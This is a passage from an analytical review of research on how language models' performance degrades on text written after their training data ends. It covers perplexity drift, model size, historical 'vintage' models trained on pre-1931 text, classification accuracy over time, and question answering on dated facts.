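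This expansion could by itself produce a smooth rise in average excess loss. If nothing else changed, excess loss would be high for pairs of years on opposite sides of 2017 and close to zero for all other pairs. The further apart two years are, the more likely they are to fall on opposite sides of 2017, so the average would still rise smoothly with distance. The full grids are better evidence than the averages. Thomas and colleagues report that excess loss rises with distance from the matching year in the grids for all three collections, which a single jump in 2017 would not produce by itself. Training and testing on the same sites in every year would separate the two causes more cleanly.

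Machine-written text is a more recent source of change. Thomas and colleagues ran a program that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a given text. For FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, the estimates were flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards. Four expressions associated with language models, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. DCLM-Baseline ends too early for this test. Such detectors make mistakes, and people may have picked up some of these expressions, but two separate measures rising from the same date are fairly convincing evidence that machine-written text increased. It cannot explain the long-term drift, which began well before 2022, but it may have sped up the drift since then.

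Changes in filtering seem to matter less. The average quality scores used to select pages for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline stayed nearly constant from year to year. The mix of quality levels in Nemotron-CC changed noticeably only in its last two years.

### Do larger models lose less?

Both main studies trained small models, the largest with 448 million weights in one study and 411 million in the other. For comparison, *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 publicly available models, and the 25 whose results it highlights range from about 0.5 billion to 36 billion weights. Commercial systems may be larger still. The two main studies' results apply to these larger models only if size makes little difference to how much worse a model predicts text written after its training.

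Lazaridou and colleagues tested this by training a 448-million-weight model on the same pre-2018 news as the smaller one. It predicted the later articles better overall, with a perplexity 5.5% lower, but it fell behind at a rate that was not statistically significantly different from the smaller model's. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on up-to-date data outperformed the larger, outdated one on both news collections. The researchers concluded that increasing model size alone does not solve the problem.

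The experiment supports a more limited conclusion. It tests a single increase in model size, of about 60%, and a difference in slope that is undetectable over that range might be obvious over a hundredfold increase. The experiment also had no control model of the larger size, so it shows how quickly the larger model fell behind over two years, but not how much better it would have done with newer training data.

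Studies that compare a wider range of model sizes disagree about whether size matters. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, performance fell roughly linearly over the years for all three sizes of T5, the largest of which has 3 billion weights. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that the age of the pretraining text mattered more for a model with 1.5 billion weights than for one with 20 million, where the effect was not significant. It suggests that a very small model may lack the capacity to learn the details that distinguish one year from another. If so, a larger model's performance can fall further as it ages, because it learned more about its own period.

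Public models with tens of billions of weights show a similar pattern. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, tested 14 models on text from every month between January 2017 and November 2023. They used the fact that a model which predicts a text well can also compress it well. Their measure, the compression rate, is the compressed size as a percentage of the original size. It rises in proportion to the loss, and lower is better. The results for Meta's first LLaMA models, whose web text came mostly from 2017 to 2020, were:

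| Model | BBC news, 2017–2022 | BBC news, 2023 | Rise | Wikipedia, 2017–2022 | Wikipedia, 2023 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 8.13 | 8.53 | 4.9% | 7.42 | 7.75 | 4.5% |
| 13 billion weights | 7.90 | 8.36 | 5.8% | 6.41 | 6.98 | 8.8% |
| 65 billion weights | 7.24 | 7.99 | 10.3% | 3.57 | 4.67 | 30.8% |

The largest model's performance fell the most on 2023 text, but it still predicted that text better than the other two models did. A developer choosing among the three for recent news would therefore pick the largest.

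Temporal degradation is probably only part of this fall. The Wikipedia test followed the same 500 articles from month to month, and large models can memorise passages from their training data. A rate of 3.57 on the older versions suggests that the largest model had memorised a good deal. As people rewrote the articles, the memorised wording no longer matched. The 2023 news articles were also somewhat harder to compress in general. Gzip, an ordinary compression program that is not trained on text from any period, had a rate about 2% higher on them. Without control models, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining rise is due to age.

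Llama-2, the successor to LLaMA, has training data up to September 2022 and can partly substitute for a control model. The two series performed about equally well on BBC news articles from before 2020. On later articles, LLaMA did markedly worse, while Llama-2 stayed steady until its own cutoff and then declined. The two series differ in more than their dates, but each began to decline near the end of its own data, so harder news articles are unlikely to be the main cause. Models with 7 billion weights or more therefore do go out of date, though the exact rate is uncertain.

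On scientific papers, all 14 models did slightly better on text from 2023 than on older text. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because academic writing has a consistent style. Their result is compatible with the 7.9% increase that Lazaridou and colleagues found for scientific abstracts, because the two studies made different comparisons. Li, Guo and colleagues compared each model with itself on older papers, while Lazaridou and colleagues compared an outdated model with an up-to-date one. As with the Amazon reviews described above, a model can do as well on new text as on old text and still do worse than an up-to-date model.

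The 2026 results allow a comparison over a longer gap. Tan and colleagues measured compression rates on text published in July 2026, almost four years after the end of Llama-2's training data. They found that size explains most of the differences between models. For news, they fitted this curve, where P is the number of weights in billions:

compression rate = 3.624 × P^(−0.214) + 6.124

According to the curve, doubling a model from 7 to 14 billion weights lowers its loss on news by about 4%. In the two news collections of 2021, missing up to two years of news raised the loss by 2% to 5%. The comparison is rough because the models and articles are different, but it suggests that somewhat old training data raises the loss about as much as doubling a model's size lowers it.

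The curve predicts a rate of 8.22 for a model with 13 billion weights on news from July 2026. Llama-2 13B did better, at 7.99. It also did better than two much newer models of similar size, Qwen3-14B (8.35) and Ministral-3-14B (8.22), but not Gemma 3 12B (7.81). On computer science papers and code, it was clearly behind all three.

Age therefore does not explain why these models score differently on news. Their developers trained them on different mixtures of news, code, mathematics and languages, which can affect how well a model predicts the average word of a news article more than several years of missing events. The average score also gives little weight to the names and numbers on which outdated models do worst. Age may still have worsened Llama-2's score, since a Llama-2 trained on text up to 2026 might have scored well below 7.99.

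## What can models trained only on decades-old text do with later material?

The web grids of Thomas and colleagues cover gaps of up to 12 years. Studying gaps of several decades requires models trained only on old text, because instructions to ignore everything after a certain date do not reliably remove an ordinary model's later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

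In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models only on text from before a set date. A model whose training text ends in 1930 cannot have memorised the answer to a question about 1960, so if the dates of the text are right, a correct answer has to come from generalisation.

### The models and their training text

The largest of these models is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call a "vintage" language model. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that date because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computing power, on a collection of web text called FineWeb. The twin is the closest thing to a control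 model for a gap this long, although its training text differs from Talkie's in more than date.

TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff and was trained on much less text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. The model has 7.24 billion weights. Training it on about 140 billion tokens took 2.6 passes through the collection.

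Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built their models for finance, where knowledge of later events would invalidate a test on old news. They trained two models on FineWeb text in chronological order and saved a copy of each after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. The larger model has 4 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens in total. They did not test the copies on text at different distances in time from their training data. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because the later copies have had more training as well as newer text.

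### How surprising are later events?

Levine and colleagues computed Talkie's loss, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", and averaged the results by decade. The loss rose after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

They call this an early attempt. Active History's essay *The Archive is Not a Toy* objects that the report makes claims about forecasting without the evidence others would need to reproduce them. Luo and colleagues have since run a similar test on Talkie and several other models, using their own benchmark, HISTORY-EVENT. It contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Both tests draw on ideas from Duderstadt and Helm's *A Model of the Language Process* (2026). The model receives a short introductory phrase, and the score covers the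 event's description and the year it happened.

| Model | Weights | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
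| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Harder descriptions do not seem to explain the rise. Llama 3.1, a modern model from Meta, had about the same loss on events from every period and did slightly better on recent ones. But it probably trained on far more modern text than historical text, so its loss may understate how hard the descriptions of recent events are.

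The historical models' loss rises by 19% to 41%, compared with the 2% to 5% that Lazaridou and colleagues found for models missing up to two years of news. Part of the difference comes from the type of text. One-line descriptions of events consist largely of names and facts, on which outdated models do worst, whereas news articles also contain a lot of ordinary language. The year adds to the difference too, because a model from 1913 gives a low probability to a number such as 1987.

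The ratios do not grow with the length of the gap. TimeCapsuleLLM has the oldest cutoff and the smallest ratio, perhaps because it learned little about the events of its own period and so had less of an advantage on them to lose after the cutoff. Llama 3.1's loss rose by as much over about two years as Talkie's did over as many as 95. Only 38 events fall after Llama's cutoff, too few for a firm comparison. Still, the similarity suggests that much of the rise happens at the cutoff, because a model may have trained on accounts of earlier events but has to predict descriptions of later ones without them. Once it has no information about any of the people or institutions in a description, another thirty years may make little difference, which would also explain why Talkie's loss levels off.

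Luo and colleagues found that the loss begins to rise shortly before each model's cutoff rather than exactly at it. In TypewriterLM's case, most of the training text dates from 1800 to 1900, so it probably contains few accounts of events from the decade before the model's cutoff.

When text from after the cutoff leaks into the training data, it can make later events look more predictable than they are. Talkie's training data went through a filter for anachronisms, but the model still has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This may be one reason its loss rises most clearly in the 1950s and 1960s instead of immediately after 1930. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks to a series on American mineral resources. The series began in 1882, and the library's records gave that date to later volumes too, including one that mentions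 the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918.

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year of each. The version of Talkie trained to follow instructions answered 34.5% correctly for events up to 1930 and none for later ones. Under a looser standard, which required only some correct detail not in the question, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. The version of TypewriterLM that did best on the strict standard answered 6.2% correctly for events before its cutoff and 0.1% for later ones. Leakage therefore seems rare, but the evidence is weaker for TypewriterLM, because a model that can recall only one in sixteen events from its own period would fail to recall most leaked events too.

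### Which skills carry over?

Predicting events depends heavily on facts, but a model could also apply general skills to things that did not exist when its training text was written. Levine and colleagues tested this with programming. They trained pairs of identically designed models, one in each pair on pre-1931 text and the other on web text, and gave both HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each prompt included a few other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every exercise.

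The historical models solved far fewer exercises than the web models, whose training text includes code, but they improved slowly with more training. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse functions. A one-character edit is weak evidence for that, particularly with 100 attempts, but it does show that a model can use the context to work with a notation from decades after its cutoff.

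On standard tests, Talkie did about as well as its modern twin in core language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge questions. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, the difference between the two models shrank by roughly half.

### Old text, less text and badly scanned text

Missing facts about the years after 1930 can't explain the other half of the difference. Levine and colleagues suspect that it comes from the subjects the old texts cover and from scanning errors. Publishers in 1930 didn't produce digital text, so software had to convert images of printed pages into letters, and it often garbled them.

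They measured the effect of these scanning errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of computing power, models trained on ordinary scanned text achieved 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The texts were the same, so their age cannot explain the difference. Scanning errors alone can make a historical model much weaker than a modern one, even on questions unrelated to dates.

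The amount of text and the size of the model matter too. The table shows accuracy on two sets of school science questions (ARC) and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would give about 25% on each.

| Model | Weights | Training text up to | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
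| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

TypewriterLM trails Qwen3-4B by 24 to 34 points, although it has nearly twice as many weights. Talkie needs about eight times as many weights as GPT-2 XL to reach a similar score on HellaSwag. TypewriterLM and GPT-2 XL both score only slightly above guessing on ARC-Challenge, although Luo and colleagues see the matching scores as a sign that TypewriterLM has real reasoning ability.

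Modern wording could also put the historical models at a disadvantage. To test this, Luo and colleagues first removed HellaSwag questions on modern topics, leaving those about activities such as cooking and fishing. Most models scored almost the same without them. They then had Claude, a modern model, rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in the style and setting of an earlier period. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's score barely changed.

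The difference between TypewriterLM and Qwen3-4B shrank from 30 points to 14, but mostly because the modern model's score fell. If the rewriting did not change how hard the questions were, unfamiliar wording lowered TypewriterLM's score on the modern version by only about 4 points. Most of its deficit on this test must then have another cause, most likely the small, imperfectly scanned corpus.

Kelly and colleagues' models avoid the problem of scanning because their text was digital from the start. On seven tests of common sense and language comprehension, the 2024 copy of their larger model averaged 58.1%, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 4B and 66.1% for LLaMA-7B. ChronoGPT's 2024 model, which has the same cutoff but is smaller and trained on far less text, averaged 48.9%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that date limits reduce performance "very little" and that the remaining difference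 is largely due to scale.

Their comparison does not test how much a date limit lowers scores. The 2024 copy has newer training text than LLaMA-7B, so missing recent text cannot be the reason it scores lower. The 9-point difference between two models with the same cutoff supports their view that scale matters. But the model that scored 58.1% is slightly below Gemma 3 1B, which scored 58.5% at a quarter of the size, so the deficit is larger than "very little" suggests.

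Yakura and colleagues observe that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Talkie and its twin come closest to such a pair. A fairer control would be trained on modern text of the same kinds as Talkie's, printed and scanned with the same errors.

### How well do modern models represent the past?

The same models also allow a test in the other direction, from later to earlier text, which is easier over gaps of a few years. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well modern models handle English from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts from the period, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897, and the right answers almost always come from the historical texts.

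They scored the models in two ways. In *likelihood scoring*, the model is given the authentic answer along with several wrong or anachronistic ones, and the answer it assigns the highest probability per token counts as its choice. In *free generation*, the model writes its own answer, and a Claude model judges the content against authentic answers. The answer to a "fill-in" question is a missing phrase or sentence, and the answer to a "writing" question is a short passage that fits the context.

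| Model | Likelihood: fill-in | Likelihood: writing | Likelihood: knowledge | Free: fill-in | Free: writing | Free: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base version | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 25.5 |
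| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | – | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

In likelihood scoring, Talkie's base version leads in every category. Its lead over its twin is the best evidence here that the period of the training text itself has an effect, because the two models have the same design and training budget. Scanning errors should have lowered Talkie's scores, so they cannot explain its lead.

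Familiarity with the sources might explain Talkie's results. Underwood and colleagues drew many of their questions from the Harvard book collection, and Talkie's makers built on the work of the group that released that collection, so Talkie may have trained on some of the same books. Underwood and colleagues checked four modern models for memorised passages and found none, but they did not check Talkie.

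Much of the lead also reflects style. Some modern models did worse than random guessing on fill-in and writing questions because they assigned a higher probability to modern-sounding wrong answers than to authentic ones. Fine-tuning on text from the period raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on fill-in questions from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to Talkie's, while its score on knowledge questions fell slightly, from 37.0% to 34.4%. This suggests that a modern model can pick up the period's style from relatively little additional training.

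The ranking reverses when the models generate text freely. GPT-6 Astra scores above 90% on both fill-in and knowledge questions, while the instruction-tuned Talkie scores 6.3% and 22.6% respectively. Talkie is worse even at making its prose fit the requested date. A classifier trained to estimate when a text was written placed Talkie's answers 12.6 years too late on average, compared with 4.0 years for GPT-6 Astra. Talkie was trained on text from the whole century but did not learn to tell one decade from another on request.

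These scores are weak evidence about the effect of time. The commercial models can reason at length before they answer, and Talkie had trouble even following the instructions for fill-in questions. Without free-generation scores for the modern twin, we can't separate the effect of the training text's period from that of general ability. Talkie did beat GPT-4o on writing questions, by 32.9% to 26.0%. Two years later, GPT-5.6 reached 71.7%, even though later models are, if anything, further from the period. Authentic answers would average about 90% on this scale, so modern models still fall short. Underwood and colleagues found that modern models tend to exaggerate the past, for example by adding "thee" and "thou" where no writer of the time would have used them.

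Perplexity, a simpler measure, gives a similar result. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) tested TimeCapsuleLLM on Victorian prose held out of its training data. Its perplexity was 37.59, 45.4% lower than GPT-2's, but larger modern models did better still. A modern developer can make up for distance from the past by training a larger model on broader text, since that can include old books. More text from before 1931 would make Talkie a better model of its own period, but that text would still contain no account of the 1960s.

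## Do classification and other labelled tasks lose accuracy over the years?

A model can get worse at predicting later text and still do a practical task as well as before. For example, it may not need recent facts to tell whether a restaurant review is favourable. Researchers have therefore also measured the effect of time on labelled tasks, in which each text has a right answer. The main studies over long gaps date from 2021 and 2022 and used small models fine-tuned on labelled examples. People now often give such tasks to a much larger general model without fine-tuning, so the older results are partly of historical interest. They are still better controlled than anything available for the newer models.

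### Eight tasks in four domains

Luu and colleagues ran more than 500 experiments, mainly with GPT-2 (released in 2019), on eight tasks covering tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. They report that over five years a classifier's F1 can fall by as much as 40 points when identifying the party of the US politician who wrote a tweet, or by as little as 1 point when predicting the star rating of a Yelp review.

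The table shows their results for the latest test period of each task, comparing a model fine-tuned on the oldest labels with one fine-tuned on labels from that period. The scores are F1, except for summaries, where they are ROUGE-L.

| Task | Oldest labels | Test period | Score with oldest labels | Score with labels from test period | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article (one of three) | 2009–2010 | 2015–2016 | 52.4 | 88.2 | 35.8 |
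| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 2015 | 2020 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 29.6 |
| Type of a scientific term, such as "method" or "task" | 1980–1999 | 2010–2016 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 15.3 |
| Conference that published a paper (AAAI or ICML) | 2009–2011 | 2018–2020 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Aspect of an issue that a news article emphasises (one of 15) | 2009–2010 | 2015–2016 | 26.0 | 33.4 | 7.4 |
| Type of a name in a tweet (person, organisation or place) | 2014 | 2019 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 5.7 |
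| Summary of a news article | 2009–2010 | 2015–2016 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 2.8 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 2013 | 2019 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |

By this comparison, the party classifier lost about 30 points rather than 40, and the publisher classifier lost more. The degradation score for party, 7.72 points a year, implies a loss of about 39 points over five years, which is close to 40. But that score combines forward and backward losses, and for party the backward loss was larger. On tweets from 2015, the 2020 classifier had an F1 of 45.8, compared with 91.4 for the 2015 classifier. The forward loss alone was about six points a year for both party and publisher.

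A loss of 30 points still left the party classifier scoring about the same as random guessing. The 2015 classifier had an F1, averaged over the two parties, of 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Random guessing gives about 49 if one party writes twice as many tweets as the other.

The main difference between predicting party and predicting star ratings is probably how long clues in the text stay reliable. Criticism of the president suggested a Republican author in 2015 and a Democratic one in 2020, because the presidency had changed parties. Complaints about slow service, however, mean the same in any year. Luu and colleagues compared the 10,000 most common words in each period and found that the vocabulary of Yelp reviews hardly changed. In the other seven tasks, scores were higher when the training and test periods shared more words, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.84, compared with 0.14 for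 Yelp. These correlations do not prove that new words caused the losses, because anything else that changes steadily over time would also correlate with the scores.

Some of the smaller losses matter more than they appear to. The top three systems on the summarisation dataset's public leaderboard were within one ROUGE-L point of each other, so training on old data lowered the score by more than the gap between first and third. On the task with 15 possible answers, training on up-to-date labels gave an F1 of only 33.4, and training on old labels lowered that by more than a fifth.

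### Tasks whose right answer does not depend on the date

Agarwal and Nenkova, however, found that a pretrained model does not necessarily get worse over time on tasks whose right answer does not depend on the date. They used four such tasks to test RoBERTa, several older systems, and a small network trained only on the labelled examples. In the table, "old labels" come from the earliest period in each dataset and "new labels" from the period just before the last test.

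| Task | Model | Old labels, first test | Old labels, last test | New labels, last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets (tests from 2015 to 2019) | RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| | no pretraining | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| Restoring capital letters in newspaper text (1990–1992 to 2002–2004) | RoBERTa | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| | no pretraining | 89.0 | 86.0 | 88.2 |
| Spotting unfavourable product reviews (2004–2006 to 2016–2018) | RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
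| | no pretraining | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| Sorting newspaper articles by subject (1990–1992 to 2002–2004) | RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| | no pretraining | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |

Across all the periods tested, RoBERTa's scores fell by a statistically significant amount only when it sorted articles by subject, and they rose significantly on product reviews. Without pretraining, scores fell significantly on every task except product reviews.

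These results conflict less with those of Luu and colleagues than they seem to. One reason is that the reassuring finding comes from comparing one model's scores at different dates, not from comparing that model with an up-to-date one. Agarwal and Nenkova also measured the benefit of newer labels, and RoBERTa gained on all four tasks, by 0.4 to 5.8 points on average.

The choice of tasks explains some of the remaining difference, but not in the way the selection rule suggests. The party and publisher tasks had the largest losses, even though their right answers don't depend on the date either. A *New York Times* article remains one, and Luu and colleagues left out politicians who changed party. A classifier can therefore lose accuracy when the right answers stay fixed, if the clues to them change. Where the two studies used similar tasks, they mostly agree. In both, accuracy held up well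 for classifying reviews and fell for sorting news articles by subject or publisher.

The exception is names in tweets, where both studies used the same collection. GPT-2 had an F1 of 74.3 on tweets from 2014, the year of its labels, and 68.9 on tweets from 2019. RoBERTa, also fine-tuned on 2014 labels, did about ten points better on the 2019 tweets than on those from 2015. The tasks differed slightly, because GPT-2 was given each name and only had to choose its type, while RoBERTa also had to find the names. But the model clearly matters, since an older system built on GloVe did the same task as RoBERTa and its score fell from 55.2 to 54.1.

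RoBERTa may have an unfair advantage here because its pretraining text included news articles up to February 2019. It could have learned about people who became prominent after 2014 even though its labels were old. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that this overlap explains their results. Two older systems, whose pretraining text mostly or entirely predated the tweets, showed no significant decline either. But these systems scored lower to begin with, and the significance test was too small to rule out a modest decline. Agarwal and Nenkova recommend that future work pretrain the same model on text from different periods, which would settle the question.

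They also found that larger models generally declined less and gained less from newer labels. On newspaper subjects, the average decline was 4.2 points for a compressed version of RoBERTa and 3.7 for the standard one. In text prediction, by contrast, larger models declined at least as fast as smaller ones. A larger model may retain more from pretraining and so depend less on its labelled examples.

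### Methods meant to withstand change

If the clues to a label change over time, a developer could try to train a model to ignore the unstable ones. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such methods work. Two of its five datasets are text. In one, a model assigns *Huffington Post* headlines to 11 news categories, with training data from 2012–2015 and test data from 2016–2018. In the other, it assigns arXiv paper titles to 172 subject categories, with training data from 2007–2016 and test data from 2017–2022. The model was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, an early pretrained model.

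With ordinary training, accuracy on headlines was 79.4% for the training years and 70.4% for the later years. For paper titles, it fell from 53.8% to 45.9%. To check whether the later texts were harder, Yao and colleagues also trained models on data from all years, which scored 78.1% on the later headlines and 52.1% on the later titles. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the age of the training data. But these models had more training examples. The test sets also contained every text from the later years, so unless the researchers removed the duplicates, the models had already trained on some of the test texts, which would exaggerate the effect of age.

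These drops are not typical of labelled tasks in general, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop and chose the dividing year that made each drop largest. They left out a weather dataset because it showed no clear drop. The papers' dates are also imprecise. Thomas and colleagues point out that each paper is dated by its latest update, so one written in 2010 and revised in 2018 counts as a 2018 paper.

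Ten alternatives to ordinary training hardly helped with headlines. The best reached 71.2%, a gain of 0.8 points, which is smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The results for paper titles differed more:

| Type of training | Accuracy on headlines, 2016–2018 | Accuracy on paper titles, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all the training years together | 70.4 | 45.9 |
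| Training on one year at a time, in order (four methods) | 69.4–70.5 | 50.2–50.4 |
| Encouraging the model to use patterns that hold in every period (five methods) | 69.5–71.2 | 35.8–47.8 |
| Averaging the weights from different points in training | 71.0 | 44.4 |

Training on one year at a time recovered more than half of the loss on paper titles. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the order, because the last years the model trains on shape it most. The method also lowered the score on the training years by about two points. It therefore seems to work by giving recent labels more weight rather than by making the model less sensitive to time.

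Four of the five methods that look for stable patterns did worse on paper titles than ordinary training did. One reason may be that many useful clues in this task change over time. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase that was once typical of papers on computer security and later became common in machine learning. A model that ignores the phrase loses information in both periods, but a model that uses it needs to associate it with different fields in different years.

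### General models without fine-tuning

The 2026 study by Thomas and colleagues covers much more capable models. They tested 19 open models and model variants on 12 dated benchmarks, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on two of those benchmarks. None of the models was fine-tuned for the tasks. The GPT-5.6 models had no web access and answered with reasoning turned off.

On the citation-matching test described earlier, both GPT-5.6 models did worse on more recent papers. The test has 5,000 examples for each year from 2012 to 2025. But both models did better on more recent news when answering 16,307 closed-book questions from StreamingQA, which draw on articles published between August 2007 and December 2020.

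None of the StreamingQA questions is about recent events, so the rise cannot mean that the models are up to date. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 in July 2026, more than five years after the last article, so the training data almost certainly covers the whole period. The models may do better on later articles because the web contains more text about 2019 than about 2008, or because the later questions are easier. Neither explanation helps predict how they would do on news from after their cutoff.

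The decline in citation matching also starts too early to be an effect of the cutoff, since papers from 2012 and 2018 both predate GPT-5.6's training cutoff. The task requires little memory, because the prompt supplies the title and abstract of every candidate paper. Longer reference lists would make it harder, and Thomas and colleagues may have added to this effect by dropping candidates with no title or abstract in their database. If older papers lack abstracts more often, the model would have fewer wrong answers to choose from for articles from 2012.

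Another of their experiments shows that a strong trend can appear entirely within a model's training period. They asked two of Google's Gemma 3 models whether Reddit posts, each with an image and a title, were true or fake. The posts came from 2012–2019, years before the models' cutoff of August 2024, and exactly half of each year's posts were fake. Both models did substantially better on later posts, which neither the cutoff nor a change in label proportions can explain.

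Changes in the difficulty of test items cannot explain every trend either. On the paper titles from *Wild-Time*, Llama 3.1 70B did better than Qwen3-32B in earlier years, but Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, was the best model in 10 of the last 11 years. If later titles were just harder for both models, both would lose accuracy, but their order would probably stay the same. All the titles date from 2022 or earlier, before either model's training cutoff, so the later papers must suit Qwen3-32B better for some reason other than its cutoff.

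Thomas and colleagues measured the effect of age more cleanly in an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability from a short description. They fine-tuned it on the same number of labelled examples drawn either from all earlier years or from only the most recent one, then tested it on the following year. The recent examples gave better average results in all 20 combinations of year and sample size, with a mean gain of 2.63 percentage points. So labels go out of date even for a model more than 70 times the size of the standard BERT, though the loss here was small. The sample from all earlier years included some recent examples, so the comparison probably understates the loss from using only old labels.

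### Which tasks lose the most?

None of these studies changed one property of a task while keeping the others fixed, so the best available evidence comes from comparing tasks.

Names are a risk mainly when the answer depends on knowing who or what they refer to. The loss was small on the task of deciding whether a name belongs to a person or a place. A model that has never encountered the name "Finola" can still tell that she is a person from a tweet in the collection that mentions "My twin sister, Finola". But a tweet attacking a senator elected in 2018 is much less useful to a 2015 classifier that has to identify the author's party. The network without pretraining, which had to learn every name from the labelled tweets, lost more than half its score in four years.

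A large loss is also likely when the link between the text and the label changes, as it did for "neural network attack". Scientific classification seems especially prone to this, because researchers move between fields and conferences change their focus. Models trained on old labels lost 13 points in telling AAAI papers from ICML papers and 15 points in classifying scientific terms. The 15-point loss was measured over a much longer gap, so it does not show that terms change faster.

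Changes in label proportions are the easiest to detect, but they poorly predict how much accuracy is lost. Luu and colleagues found clear changes in three tasks (party, conference and the aspect that a news article emphasises), with losses ranging from 7 to 30 points. The publisher task had the largest loss of all, although the researchers had given each publisher an equal share of the articles in every period.

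Even for party, the reversal in proportions alone can explain little of the drop. Suppose the 2015 classifier recognised 94% of Republican tweets and 88% of Democratic ones. With two Republican tweets for every Democratic one, its F1 would be about 91, close to its actual score. If the proportions reversed and nothing else changed, its F1 would still be about 89. The actual F1 fell to 48 because the classifier could no longer recognise the parties from what they wrote. The old proportions may have made this worse, since a classifier with few reliable clues tends to predict the most common label in its training data.

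## How well do models answer questions drawn from the news of different years?

The difficulty of a news question depends on what the model has to do to answer it. If the event happened before the training cutoff and the prompt contains only the question, the model has to recall a fact. If the event happened later, the training text contains no account of it, and the model has to predict. If the prompt includes an article with the answer, the model only has to find it in the text.

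The same question can require prediction from an older model but only recall from a newer one. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore tests recall and prediction of dated facts separately in GPT-5 and other models. It also compares how often each model claims to know a fact with how often it answers correctly.

### Facts that change from year to year

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues generated 438 questions about who held 22 roles in 11 countries. They trained one model on news up to the end of 2012, another up to the end of 2013, and so on to 2019. They fine-tuned each model on questions about 2011 to teach it the format, then asked it who held each office in 2019. Models whose training data ended earlier were substantially less accurate, except that the 2019 model did slightly worse than the 2018 model. The researchers attributed this exception to noise in the dataset, and noticed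 that the 2019 model mixed up the American and Russian presidents, whose names often appeared together in that year's news.

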